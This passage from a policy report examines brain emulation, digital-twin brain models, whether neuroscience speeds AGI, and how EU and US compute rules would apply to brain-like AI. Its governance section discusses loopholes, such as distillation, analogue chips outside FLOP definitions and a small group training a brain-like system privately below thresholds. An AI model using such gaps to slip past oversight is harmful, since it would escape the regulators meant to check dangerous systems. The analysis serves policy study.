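Developers who want a fly to play a human game can hardly avoid this problem. A fly has no neurons for firing a gun, so the developers have to decide how its neurons will control the buttons. If they choose the neurons by hand, the fly will probably play badly, but if they let a program learn the connection, the program may be responsible for most of the fly's performance. A better test would leave the measured wiring unchanged and use a task for which the fly already has the senses and muscles, such as turning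 towards a smell. Mineault considers a full loop with an intact connectome a problem for professional research, but expects that some real science may come out of the hobbyists' experiments.

Some spectators worried that the developers were torturing the virtual flies. Mineault says that nobody has uploaded a fly and that the virtual brains are not conscious.

### Models fitted to recordings

Other researchers train an AI model to predict a brain's activity without modelling its wiring. Stanford University's *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research* (2025) describes how Andreas Tolias and his colleagues built the MICrONS group's model of the mouse visual cortex this way. They recorded more than 900 minutes of brain activity from eight mice watching clips from action films such as *Mad Max*, while cameras tracked the animals' eyes and behaviour. They chose action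 films because mice see movement much better than detail.

The team first trained a shared model on the combined data, then adapted it to individual mice with a little extra training. The finished twin predicted how tens of thousands of neurons would respond to new films and to still images, which it had not been trained on. It also predicted the neurons' locations, although its training data contained only their activity. Tolias wants to run many experiments on the model and repeat the most promising ones in a real brain.

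This kind of twin reproduces measured activity in detail, but its connections don't correspond to the mouse's synapses, so researchers cannot cut one to learn what the same cut would do to the animal. Shiu's model allows that kind of experiment, but its creators acknowledge that its firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

On 2 November 2026 Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute announced a plan to apply the fitted approach to people. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the Stanford Digital Brain Project will collect about 14,000 hours of recordings from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them. The project will use fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG). fMRI, done here in an unusually powerful 7-tesla scanner, shows fairly precisely where activity occurs but responds slowly. MEG detects the magnetic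 fields that active neurons produce, and it follows changes within milliseconds but locates them less precisely.

The project would have over 900 times as many hours of data as the mouse study, and about 140 hours per person. But the hours are not equivalent, because the mouse study recorded individual neurons. Both of Stanford's methods, like the scans behind Fudan's model, blend the signals of many thousands of neurons, and more hours of recording will not separate them.

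The Transmitter reports doubts about both the project's scientific usefulness and its feasibility. Collecting all the data on a single machine would take nearly eight hours of scanning every day for five years. Each volunteer would spend the equivalent of three and a half working weeks being recorded. But recording the same people for many hours should make it easier to learn what is particular to each brain, which short scans of many people cannot show.

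Technology companies are trying the same approach. According to IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Meta's TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity in people who watch films, listen to speech or read, including some people it was not trained on. The researchers interviewed there caution that experiments still need to confirm such predictions and that brain recordings are expensive to collect. A well-funded company can buy more computing power much more easily than more recordings.

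### A small field with few funders

An estimated fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Most of the money for the fly models came from organisations with wider aims, such as NIH and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity. These funders wanted tools and basic science, and emulation researchers benefited from the published data. Eon, whose central goal is emulation, could build its demonstration quickly because other groups had already funded and shared nearly all the parts.

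The Stanford project relies on a few wealthy donors, mainly the venture capitalist Mark Stevens and his wife Mary. The philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai is also contributing. Stanford would not disclose the amount of funding, so outsiders cannot compare the project's cost with that of the public programmes or judge whether it can pay for 14,000 hours of scanning.

Private funding also affects how companies describe their results, because start-ups need investors and headlines attract them. Zeleznikow-Johnston estimates that a few hundred neuroscientists would have read Eon's technical account on its own, while the claim of an upload reached millions. He fears that money will go to the groups with the boldest claims and that disappointment will then damage a field still trying to be taken seriously. He wants funding for slower work, including recording from single neurons of each of the fly's thousands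 of types and filming brain activity while flies walk or follow a smell. Those measurements could replace the identical neurons and the single constant in Shiu's model with real values.

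## Whether brain research brings AGI sooner

Brain research could bring AGI sooner in two ways. A complete emulation of a human brain would itself be a general intelligence. Researchers working towards an emulation could also discover how the brain learns, and engineers could use this to build AGI without copying a brain. These possibilities need different evidence, because a useful discovery could come decades before a finished emulation.

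### Emulation without a theory of intelligence

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) is a detailed plan for copying a human brain into a computer, written after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. Its central hypothesis is that a team could copy a brain without understanding the whole of it. The team would need a database of the brain's parts and connections, and the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. If the brain relies on rhythmic firing to combine the features of an object, for example, a correct model would produce the same rhythm even if its builders didn't know what it was for.

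In 2008, emulation had an advantage over other routes to AGI. A team copying a brain could at least estimate the microscope resolution, memory and computing power it needed, whereas AI researchers could not say how far they were from success.

The plan depends on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. A programmer can emulate an old computer by reproducing its logical operations without modelling the currents in its transistors, because small variations in current do not change the logic. The brain may have a similar cut-off, perhaps at the synapse, below which the details do not affect behaviour. If there is no cut-off, emulation is not feasible. Most workshop participants expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and chemical concentrations inside cells.

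Sandberg and Bostrom concluded from trends in computing that human brain emulation should be possible before the middle of the century if models with ion channels are detailed enough. They estimated that a simpler model of spiking neurons would need 10^18 calculations a second. A million dollars would buy that much computing power in 2019 if supercomputers kept improving at the same rate, or in 2042 on a slower trend for ordinary computers. The supercomputer trend has already failed. NVIDIA's H100 performs 67 trillion such calculations a second, so the model would need about 15,000 of them, which cost far more than a million dollars.

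The roadmap also contains an early form of a later objection. Sandberg and Bostrom accepted that a team would need some understanding of the brain to know which data to collect and how to test the result. They listed AI among the fields that could use partial results and mentioned that AI might overtake emulation.

### The warning about brain-inspired AI

People worried about AI tended to favor emulation at first. Salamon wrote in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that the vast majority of participants in a 2009 workshop thought it would be a safer route to AGI. She suggested that people could use their knowledge of human psychology to choose whom to emulate, and that fast copies of those people could help monitor later, less human AI systems.

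Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser warned that partial knowledge of the brain could produce brain-inspired AI before anyone completed an emulation. The warning came out of a two-day workshop after the 2011 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, and appeared in their report on it. Nick Bostrom raised the same concern in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described the link between emulation research and brain-inspired AI as a case of technology coupling, in which work on one technology reliably leads to another. The resulting AI might have much of the brain's ability to learn without having human motives.

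The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody can emulate a brain without learning a good deal about how its parts compute and change.
2. This knowledge arrives in pieces, some of them long before a complete emulation.
3. Engineers can build AGI from some of the pieces and use methods of their own for the rest.
4. Somebody will do so once the pieces are available.
5. No other method produces AGI first.

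The first four premises imply that AGI will arrive before an emulation, but the fifth is also needed to imply that brain research brings AGI sooner. If language models reach AGI in the early 2030s, AGI will have arrived before an emulation, but brain research may not have contributed to it.

### Testing the premises

The claim that simulating a brain requires understanding it is well supported. Byrnes (2023), in *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, points out that a connectome leaves out gene expression, neuropeptides and the brain's non-neuronal cells. Nobody can measure and simulate everything inside every cell, so modellers have to work out which details they can ignore. Shiu's team faced this problem on a small scale when they needed an idea of the circuit's function to see why their fly model could not explain the effect of the neuron Phantom.

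Research on whole brain emulation is also likely to produce knowledge in pieces, before anyone can emulate a whole brain. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* calls these pieces partial brain emulations. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count as one. The essay considers whether a team could avoid producing them by copying a brain without studying it, or by keeping all the work secret until the end. A scanner that recorded every atom might make copying without study possible, but no such scanner exists. Secrecy would require a very large project to keep its methods and staff from reaching AI companies for many years.

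Researchers have mapped wiring first, and the rules of lasting plasticity are among the hardest things to measure. The essay compares the usefulness of an emulation without those rules, a "one-minute-human", to that of a modern language model. The rules are the piece most valuable to AI developers, but they may come late.

Emulation researchers might also help AI developers by using machine learning to fill gaps in their brain models. Training a program to do something useful is easier than training it to do the same thing the way the brain does, so a team could end up with a capable hybrid that was less human than the model it started from. Hobbyists have made crude hybrids of this kind by linking fly connectomes to video games.

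It is plausible that a few pieces of knowledge about the brain would be enough for AGI, but there is little evidence for this. An engineer can manage with less knowledge than an emulator, because the engineer only needs something that works and the emulator has to match a real brain. But brain-inspired companies have had modest success, and MICrONS, which set out to find the cortex's algorithms, has not supplied a standard method for AI. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* accepts that AI has taken few ideas from the brain and explains this by how little neuroscientists have discovered so far. That explanation is fair, but it leaves hardly any support in the historical record for the claim that a few pieces would be enough.

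If brain research produced a useful algorithm, someone would very probably try it. The essay mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist wants to collect data at several scales to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Testing an algorithm takes few resources compared with building an emulation, as the small team behind the Hierarchical Reasoning Model showed.

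### Byrnes on learning and innate drives

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, thinks the effect on AI depends on which part of the brain researchers come to understand. In his theory, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, while the hypothalamus and brainstem do other work, including producing innate drives such as hunger and the social instincts.

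DeepMind's Atari program got its rewards from the game's score, so it did not have to work out what was rewarding. An animal has no such score, so its brain has to calculate that food is rewarding when the animal is hungry. In Byrnes's theory, the circuits for this are largely innate. He complains that most neuroscientists with a talent for AI study how rewards change the brain, when he would prefer them to study how the brain computes rewards.

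Byrnes wants researchers to understand the innate drives first and the cortex's learning algorithms much later. If researchers worked out the algorithms first, engineers could build a powerful learning system without knowing how to give it anything like compassion. He also wants AGI to arrive later so that people have more time to make it safe.

He has three reasons for thinking that connectomics would help on balance:

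- A map of the cortex mostly records what an animal has already learned. In AI terms, it shows the trained parameters and gives only indirect evidence about the algorithm that set them.
- The hypothalamus and brainstem contain hundreds of specialised circuits, each with its own wiring. Researchers have measured few of them outside areas of medical interest, such as hunger, so cheap maps would add a great deal.
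- A complete human connectome would keep emulation possible. If researchers already had one when they learned enough to build brain-like AGI, an emulation might follow almost immediately. With secrecy and luck, Byrnes thinks, there could be a few years in which only emulations existed.

In *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, Marblestone and Payne base a policy proposal on the second reason. They note that the pieces of cortex mapped so far do not include the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour. They think maps of these structures could help engineers design better reward functions.

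The case for connectomics is reasonable for maps that show only wiring, but it weakens as the maps improve. Molecular labels that identify receptors in the hypothalamus would identify them in the cortex too, where they could provide clues about plasticity. A laboratory could also compare the brains of trained and untrained animals to look for traces of the learning rule. People studying either part of the brain could use cheaper microscopes and better tracing software, whatever the original funder intended.

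A human connectome also looks less likely to be ready in time than it once did. In 2023 Byrnes wrote that it was not crazy to hope for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer at the Princeton laboratory behind the fly map replied that even a mouse connectome within a decade would be somewhat optimistic. By November 2026 nobody had mapped a whole mouse brain, and a macaque has over 80 times as many neurons as a mouse.

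Byrnes's order of priorities matters most if AGI comes from understanding the cortex. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)* (2025), he discussed why brain-inspired methods might be the most plausible route to AGI. He assumes in his essay on connectomics that language models will stop improving before they can radically transform the world. They have improved a great deal since he wrote it, which makes AGI more likely to arrive without help from a connectome, though he may still be right about their limits.

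### Which comes first

Schons guesses that the first human emulation could run by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. He calls this estimate optimistic, and it depends on first succeeding with a much smaller brain. He says it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer, which would move the date to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He also expects the first human emulation to combine data from many people, so it would not preserve anyone's personality.

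A May 2026 article from the Allen Institute likewise puts human emulation "a few decades away" and emulations of a fly and a zebrafish three to eight years away. The article is not independent confirmation, because it reports on the emulation study that Schons led and that the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote.

Forecasts for AGI vary even more. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives much later dates. If AGI arrives before 2100, the median forecast is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with unusually good forecasting records. The institute sets a high standard for AGI, which must outperform 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical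 occupation.

If the Metaculus date is right, AGI would arrive about 15 years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. On the institute's dates, the two would arrive at about the same time. But that comparison uses a median forecast for AGI and an optimistic one for emulation, and Schons's error bars extend almost entirely toward later dates. AGI is therefore likely, but not certain, to come first on either forecast.

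These dates also limit how much emulation research can contribute. If AGI arrives in 2032, the field will perhaps have produced at most a good emulation of a fly or a young fish by then. If it arrives in 2050, researchers will have had time to study learning in mice, and a useful discovery will be more likely.

### A memo's estimates, and how they hold up

The most detailed attempt to calculate the effect is an online memo from 2026, which its author wrote with the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. The author says that the ideas are their own, but that the model wrote most of the appendices, which are less polished. Many of the calculations are in those appendices, so they need checking.

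The table compares the memo's main estimates for a human brain with figures from Schons or derived from his. A microscope-year is one microscope running for a year.

| Quantity | Memo | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning with electron microscopes | 190,000 microscope-years | 240,000, by scaling up the Wellcome Trust's plan for a mouse |
| Cost with electron microscopes | About $100 billion | About $100 billion for the first human connectome |
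| Cost with expansion microscopy | About $4 billion | No separate figure |
| Computing in real time, without shortcuts | 14 exaflops | About 10 exaflops |
| GPUs for one emulation | 10,000 to 40,000 | 20,000 |

Most of the figures agree well, but the $4 billion estimate for the scan needs explanation. The scan would use about 16,000 fast light microscopes for a year. Existing microscopes of this type do not show enough detail to trace every neuron, so the memo's estimate assumes that engineers can combine their speed with the resolution of a much slower method. It also excludes data storage, which could cost another $2.4 billion for a year at cloud prices.

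The agreement on GPUs is partly a coincidence. Schons's figure appears to be for the simplest possible neurons, while the memo uses five segments per neuron and includes lasting plasticity. The memo reduces the computation by updating each synapse only when a spike arrives, as neuromorphic chips do, instead of 10,000 times a second. Memory then becomes the main constraint. The synapses need about 3.5 petabytes, and an H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 44,000 GPUs. The memo's central estimate of 20,000 requires discarding many of the weakest synapses, which nobody has shown to be harmless in such a model.

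A human brain emulation would be a major scientific achievement but an expensive way to obtain intelligence. At $2 an hour per GPU, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with perhaps $200 for a skilled professional. Even if the emulation ran five times faster than a living brain, its work would cost 40 times as much as the professional's.

The memo also contains mistakes. It describes a four-year scan of a whole mouse brain with 20 electron microscopes as if it had happened. According to one appendix, a cubic millimetre of tissue expands into a block 16 centimetres wide with a volume of 4 litres. At the 16-fold expansion this assumes, the block would be 1.6 centimetres wide with a volume of 4 millilitres, so the estimate of laboratory space is a thousand times too large. Neither mistake affects the main conclusions, but they are a reason to check the other numbers before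 trusting them.

### Would an emulation follow soon after AGI?

The memo also discusses how quickly AGI could finish an emulation. Even if AGI could do all the programming, tracing and experimental design, some of the work would still require a laboratory. Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before researchers can measure how their synapses change. A careful team would then test the whole procedure on mice, because scanning destroys the brain and they could not go back to take a measurement they had missed. Preparing human tissue would take several more weeks.

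The total is about six months if everything works the first time, and more realistically over a year. This seems closer to a minimum than a best guess. Nobody knows how many measurements the plasticity rules require. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Schons also doubts that AI would speed up the whole process as much as individual steps, because dozens of steps have to happen in sequence and many depend on chemistry and handling tissue.

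### Where the estimate of one day comes from

To estimate the effect of spending $100 million on emulation before AGI, the memo uses a simple formula:

days saved = 365 × (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million / yearly spending on relevant neuroscience)

The central values are 3 percent for neuroscience's share and 7 percent for the spending ratio, which give 365 × 0.03 × 0.07 ≈ 0.8 days. The low estimate is 0.2 days and the high estimate is 4 days.

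The spending ratio is uncertain, but this has little effect on the result. The memo's calculation uses $1 billion to $2 billion a year for the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Elsewhere, the memo cites Zanichelli and colleagues for a figure of only $0.5 billion for all basic neuroscience. That seems too low, since the US BRAIN Initiative alone has $429 million for 2026. Using the $0.5 billion figure would raise the central result only to about 2 days.

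The memo's estimate of neuroscience's share of AI progress is the weaker of its two estimates. It is based partly on a list of 20 major advances in AI, from the neural network to the training of chatbots with human feedback. By the memo's count, neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, weakly influenced five and had no influence on the other 13. The two it strongly influenced, the neural network and the convolutional network, both date from before 1990.

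The list counts all 20 advances equally. The first is the idea of a neural network, and nearly all the others are ways of building or training one, so they would have had little use without it. Counting every advance equally can therefore badly underestimate the value of a single discovery.

### One algorithm and the average

The essay on partial emulations suggests a strong reply to the memo. It argues that a project close to a real emulation would uncover something far more powerful than anything AI developers have borrowed from neuroscience so far. Because this would be one discovery rather than a steady contribution, an average over past research is weak evidence about it.

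Suppose one discovery about how the brain learns would bring AGI five years, or about 1,800 days, sooner. If $100 million of extra research has a 1 in 2,000 chance of producing that discovery, the expected gain is just under a day, close to the memo's estimate. A 1 in 100 chance gives an expected gain of 18 days, and a 1 in 10 chance gives six months. Nobody has good evidence for any of these probabilities.

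The memo bases its high estimate of 4 days on a possible breakthrough. Its author assumes a 20 percent chance per decade of a discovery that saves five years, an expected gain of one year per decade, and considers this generous. But the calculation also assumes that an extra $100 million contributes to the breakthrough in proportion to its share of the total research budget. The money could contribute far more or less, depending on what it pays for. If Byrnes is right, wiring maps are unlikely to reveal the cortex's learning algorithm. Experiments that measure how synapses change over hours and days would be much more likely to reveal it, and an emulation that learns also requires such experiments.

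A test could show whether the reply is correct. Neuroscientists would first have to measure a learning rule in living tissue that AI engineers did not already have, or the credit would be as disputed as it is for experience replay. An independent group would then train two networks with the same data and computing power, one with the new rule and one with the best existing method. A large saving, such as needing a tenth of the data, would be strong evidence that brain research can bring AGI sooner if it persisted as the networks grew. The group would also have to check whether the advantage disappeared without the borrowed rule. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model did not do well in that kind of test.

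No learning rule borrowed from the brain has passed such a test at the scale of today's leading models. The first good opportunity to find one that does may be an emulation of a fly or zebrafish that learns as the animal does. If AI developers studied the emulation's complete learning rules and found nothing that improved their systems, the case that brains use a decisive algorithm would be weaker, although its supporters could still argue that only mammals have it.

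## Whether brain-like AI can be governed

Governments can regulate AI through the computation used to train it, the chips it uses and the conditions attached to research funding. They wrote most of these rules with language models in mind, and some fit brain-like systems better than others. Rules also tend to weaken when governments or companies think they are in a race.

### Who is racing whom

Two surveys from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried to list every active AGI project in the world. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) found 45. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) found 72 in 37 countries. The 2020 survey also found that at least 70 projects had been active in 2017, so most of the increase came from better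 searching.

The 2020 survey counts brain emulation as a type of AGI, so it lists brain projects alongside AI companies. The four largest projects by staff were Blue Brain, the Human Brain Project, DeepMind and OpenAI. The survey also includes the China Brain Project and Vicarious.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government projects and concluded that no government was aggressively pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Only nine projects had identifiable military connections, mostly for basic research. Five were based in China, and six operated in both China and the United States. The conclusion depends partly on how the survey classifies projects, since it counts the Human Brain Project as academic although the EU paid for most of it. But by 2020 that project was building an atlas and a software platform, so its size is weak evidence that anyone was pursuing AGI.

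The survey relied on public sources, mostly in English, and would have missed a secret programme. It is also six years old. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project have since closed, while OpenAI and DeepMind are among the leading developers of language models. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. Brain projects are a small part of the rivalry between the US and China over AI.

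The brain programmes have mostly cooperated with each other. In December 2017 several of them agreed to form the International Brain Initiative, which now links programmes in the United States, Europe, China, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. It works on shared data standards, ethics and training. It cannot direct its members' budgets, so it is only modest evidence that there is no race.

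How much researchers publish is better evidence of whether states expect a decisive advantage from this research. The fly's wiring map is free to download, and Pan and colleagues posted the code for SpikingBrain publicly online. A state that expected such an advantage would probably keep more of the research secret. The same openness would make a dangerous discovery hard to contain, because rivals could copy a published algorithm within days.

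### What the EU's AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act sorts models partly by training computation, measured in FLOP. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set two levels:

- Above 10^23 FLOP, a model that can generate language, or make images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
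- Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Its provider must also assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

Brain simulations fall far outside these rules. CerebroSim, the Chinese simulation with 86 billion neurons, ran for about 48 minutes at 24.44 petaflops, or about 7 × 10^19 operations. That is about 1/140,000 of the higher threshold, and none of them were used for training. The Commission also says that a model trained only to predict weather or physical systems, for example, is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP.

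An emulated person would fit the rules badly for a different reason. Technicians would measure most of the emulation's parameters from a brain instead of training them, so its official training computation could be very low even if it could do any office job. Under the law, a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP still counts as general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Officials can use that power only if they know that the model exists and what it can do.

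The Act's unit of measurement, the FLOP, causes another problem. The Act defines it as an operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use for fractions and very large values. Many neuromorphic chips work with whole numbers, and analogue circuits like those in BrainScaleS do not calculate with numbers. On a literal reading, a network trained entirely on such hardware would have used no FLOPs. This hardly matters while engineers train nearly all large networks on GPUs, but lawmakers would have to change the definition if Unconventional AI or a competitor succeeded in training large models on analogue chips.

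The Act also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which covers most university brain models while they stay in the laboratory. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that lawmakers did not account for researchers who publish models alongside their papers, on sites such as GitHub. Under the Commission's guidelines, uploading a general-purpose model to a public repository counts as placing it on the market. A laboratory can therefore lose the exemption by publishing its model, while a company that experiments on a brain-like system in private may keep it. The company loses the exemption if it uses the model in processes essential to serving customers, or in ways that affect people's rights.

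### SpikingBrain's training computation

SpikingBrain, the brain-inspired language model from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a good test of the thresholds because its creators published the necessary numbers. The Commission accepts this approximation for ordinary large language models:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. SpikingBrain-7B has 7 billion parameters, and its conversion used about 150 billion tokens:

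6 × (7 × 10^9) × (150 × 10^9) = 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

The calculation for the larger model should include only the 12 billion parameters it uses for each token. With 160 billion tokens, the result is 1.2 × 10^22. Using all 76 billion parameters would give 7.3 × 10^22, which is six times too high. Later fine-tuning adds little, since the 1.15 million examples contained at most about 9 billion tokens, 6 percent of the smaller model's total.

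By these figures, neither conversion reaches the lower threshold of 10^23. But both models started from Qwen2.5-7B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). That training took

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) = 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The Commission says that developers who build on existing parameters must count the computation that produced them. The table includes that computation. The figure for the 2026 successor is based on an assumed 36 trillion training tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

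| Model | Conversion alone, FLOP | With the base model, FLOP | Share of the 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpikingBrain-7B | 6.3 × 10^21 | 7.6 × 10^23 | 8% |
| SpikingBrain-76B | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 8% |
| SpikingBrain2.0 | 0.4–2.5 × 10^21 | 8.7 × 10^23 | 9% |

With the base model included, all three are well above the general-purpose threshold and far below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. Whether SpikingBrain counts as a general-purpose model depends on its inherited parameters, but no reasonable method of counting would bring it near the systemic-risk threshold.

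SpikingBrain-7B's creators may still have few duties under the Act. Someone who modifies another company's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Converting an existing model into SpikingBrain-7B took less than 1 percent. The team would have had to train on 6 trillion tokens to reach a third.

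The one-third rule is only a guide to whether a modification has significantly changed a model's abilities or risks. It works well for SpikingBrain, because the conversion made the model faster on long texts and slightly worse at most tests. It would work poorly if a team installed a much better learning rule in an existing model, because the model's abilities could then change a great deal with little additional computation.

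Such estimates are rough, and two for SpikingBrain2.0 differ by a factor of six. The formula gives 4.2 × 10^20 operations for its 5 billion parameters and 14 billion tokens. The Commission also lets developers multiply the number of chips by their running time, speed and rate of use. Pan and colleagues report 4,656 hours on NVIDIA A100 chips for the language model, which gives 2.5 × 10^21 operations at the Commission's example values of 300 trillion operations a second and 50 percent use. The first figure omits fine-tuning, and the second may be too high, since the chips could have run well below that rate. Developers are supposed to estimate their total to within 30 percent, which could be difficult for an unusual architecture close to a threshold.

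The successor also learned by distillation, in which a new model is trained to reproduce the outputs of an existing one. Developers don't have to count the computation that trained the existing model. A team could therefore start a brain-like network from random parameters, train it on a powerful language model's outputs and report only a small amount of computation. It would still have to count the computation used to generate any private training data.

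### American thresholds, chip controls and sanctions

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. SpikingBrain-7B used less than 1 percent of that amount, even counting the training of its base model. California counts whole-number operations as well as floating-point ones, which covers digital neuromorphic chips but not analogue circuits. The California law's heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a start-up the size of Sapient, the maker of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, would avoid them however capable its model was.

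US export controls work earlier in the process, by limiting the chips a developer can buy. Since October 2022 American companies have needed a licence to sell advanced AI chips to China. Under one test, a chip's score is its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Chips that score 4,800 or more are controlled, and NVIDIA's A100 scores 4,992.

Neuromorphic hardware scores low on this measure. DarwinWafer, a disc holding 64 of Zhejiang University's chips, performs at most 64 trillion synaptic operations a second. If each operation counts as a multiplication and an addition on 8-bit numbers, the score is 2 × 64 × 8 = 1,024. The formula therefore misses a machine with 150 million neurons, but this gap is small at present because nobody can train a leading AI model on such a machine.

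SpikingBrain also shows how little chip controls affect small projects. The first version ran on Chinese processors, and the second used A100s. Laboratories can legally keep using chips they bought before October 2022, so this doesn't prove a breach of the rules. A training run that 32 chips can finish in nine days is too small for chip controls to prevent. The controls are a much greater obstacle to a company that needs tens of thousands of chips.

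The US government can also restrict trade with particular organisations. In December 2021 the Commerce Department put China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its research institutes on the Entity List, so exporters need a licence to supply them. The department accused them of using biotechnology for military purposes, including "purported brain-control weaponry", but did not publish evidence of a working weapon. None of these organisations built the Chinese chips, simulations or language models described in earlier sections.

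In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to its list, accusing it of developing large AI models and chips for defence purposes. The SpikingBrain paper, which appeared six months later, gives the academy as one author's second affiliation. The project used a Chinese language model and Chinese processors, so it needed few American products, and sanctions have little effect on such a project.

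### Byrnes and the brain in a basement

All the computing rules rest on the assumption that dangerous AI takes an enormous amount of training. Steven Byrnes, whose views on connectomics appear in the previous section, disputes this in his June 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*. He argues as follows:

1. The human cortex learns language, science and engineering, none of which evolution could have prepared it for in detail. It must therefore use a fairly general learning algorithm.
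2. Researchers have not found that algorithm, and today's language models do not use it.
3. Once somebody finds it, a small team could get from an unimpressive program to a superhuman one with little further research.
4. The training would need so little computation that rules aimed at large data centres would miss it.

The fourth step depends on how much computation the brain's learning is worth. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several methods of estimating the brain's computing power. Most gave between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP per second, and he thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance. Twenty years is about 6.3 × 10^8 seconds, so one can work out the cost of a human upbringing:

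| Computation for one second of brain activity, FLOP | Twenty years of learning, FLOP | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above California's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6.3 × 10^21 | No | No |
| 10^15 | 6.3 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 10^17 | 6.3 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 1.4 × 10^19 (detailed emulation) | 8.8 × 10^27 | Yes | Yes |

At Carlsmith's preferred figure, a human upbringing takes slightly less computation than Alibaba used to train Qwen2.5-7B. A thousand NVIDIA H100 chips at half their peak speed could do that much computation in about 15 days, for roughly $700,000 at $2 an hour per chip. The last row uses the memo's estimate from the previous section for emulating a whole brain. An engineer with the right algorithm would not have to emulate one.

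The arithmetic makes Byrnes's fourth step plausible, but it does not show that the algorithm exists in a form engineers can use. A child also starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and nobody knows how much computation it would take to find an equivalent starting point. The brain-inspired systems tested so far, such as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, offer little support for the fourth step.

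The third step is even weaker. New methods in AI usually work badly at first and improve through many experiments. Those experiments need chips, and chip sellers or cloud companies might notice the orders. But the experiments would not count toward the EU thresholds, because the Commission excludes computation that improves a model only through what people learn from it.

Large companies would also have strong reasons to use a better algorithm with far more computation than the minimum. If one of them discovered or copied it early, its first powerful model might well exceed the thresholds. The hardest case for regulators is a small group that finds the algorithm, tells nobody and uses the system privately. The Commission's power to designate a model would help little there. Lowering the threshold to 10^23 would bring in many ordinary language models without covering everything in the table.

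Byrnes's argument is a good reason not to rely on computing thresholds alone. Regulators could also require developers to report unexpected jumps in ability, whatever hardware they used, and protect employees who report them. Such rules would help with companies that have something to lose by breaking them, but not with a group determined to hide its work.

### Rules for neurotechnology and the Human Brain Project's ethics work

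Other rules concern brains instead of computers. In December 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted a recommendation on responsible innovation in neurotechnology. It defines neurotechnology to include devices and procedures that "emulate" human neural systems. Under its nine principles, governments should protect personal brain data and watch for misuse. In November 2025 UNESCO's member states adopted a broader recommendation that emphasises mental privacy and freedom of thought.

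Neither text is legally binding. They apply most directly to projects that record from people, such as the Stanford Digital Brain Project. They could help volunteers insist on proper consent and limits on the reuse of their data. They contain no test for when an AI system trained on those data becomes dangerous, and they hardly apply when a company borrows an idea from a published paper.

The Human Brain Project tried to build ethics into its research. EU rules required its work to focus exclusively on civil applications, but brain-like chips and models of perception could also interest armed forces. In 2018 the project's ethics group published an opinion on "responsible dual use". The group argued that the usual division between civil and military research was too simple, and asked researchers to consider political, security and intelligence uses as well.

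The project changed some of its procedures. Its scientific divisions appointed ethics rapporteurs, researchers could register concerns, and a working group dealt with dual use. The most lasting change may be to data access. EBRAINS, the project's successor, requires users to identify themselves and accept a data agreement before downloading sensitive human data.

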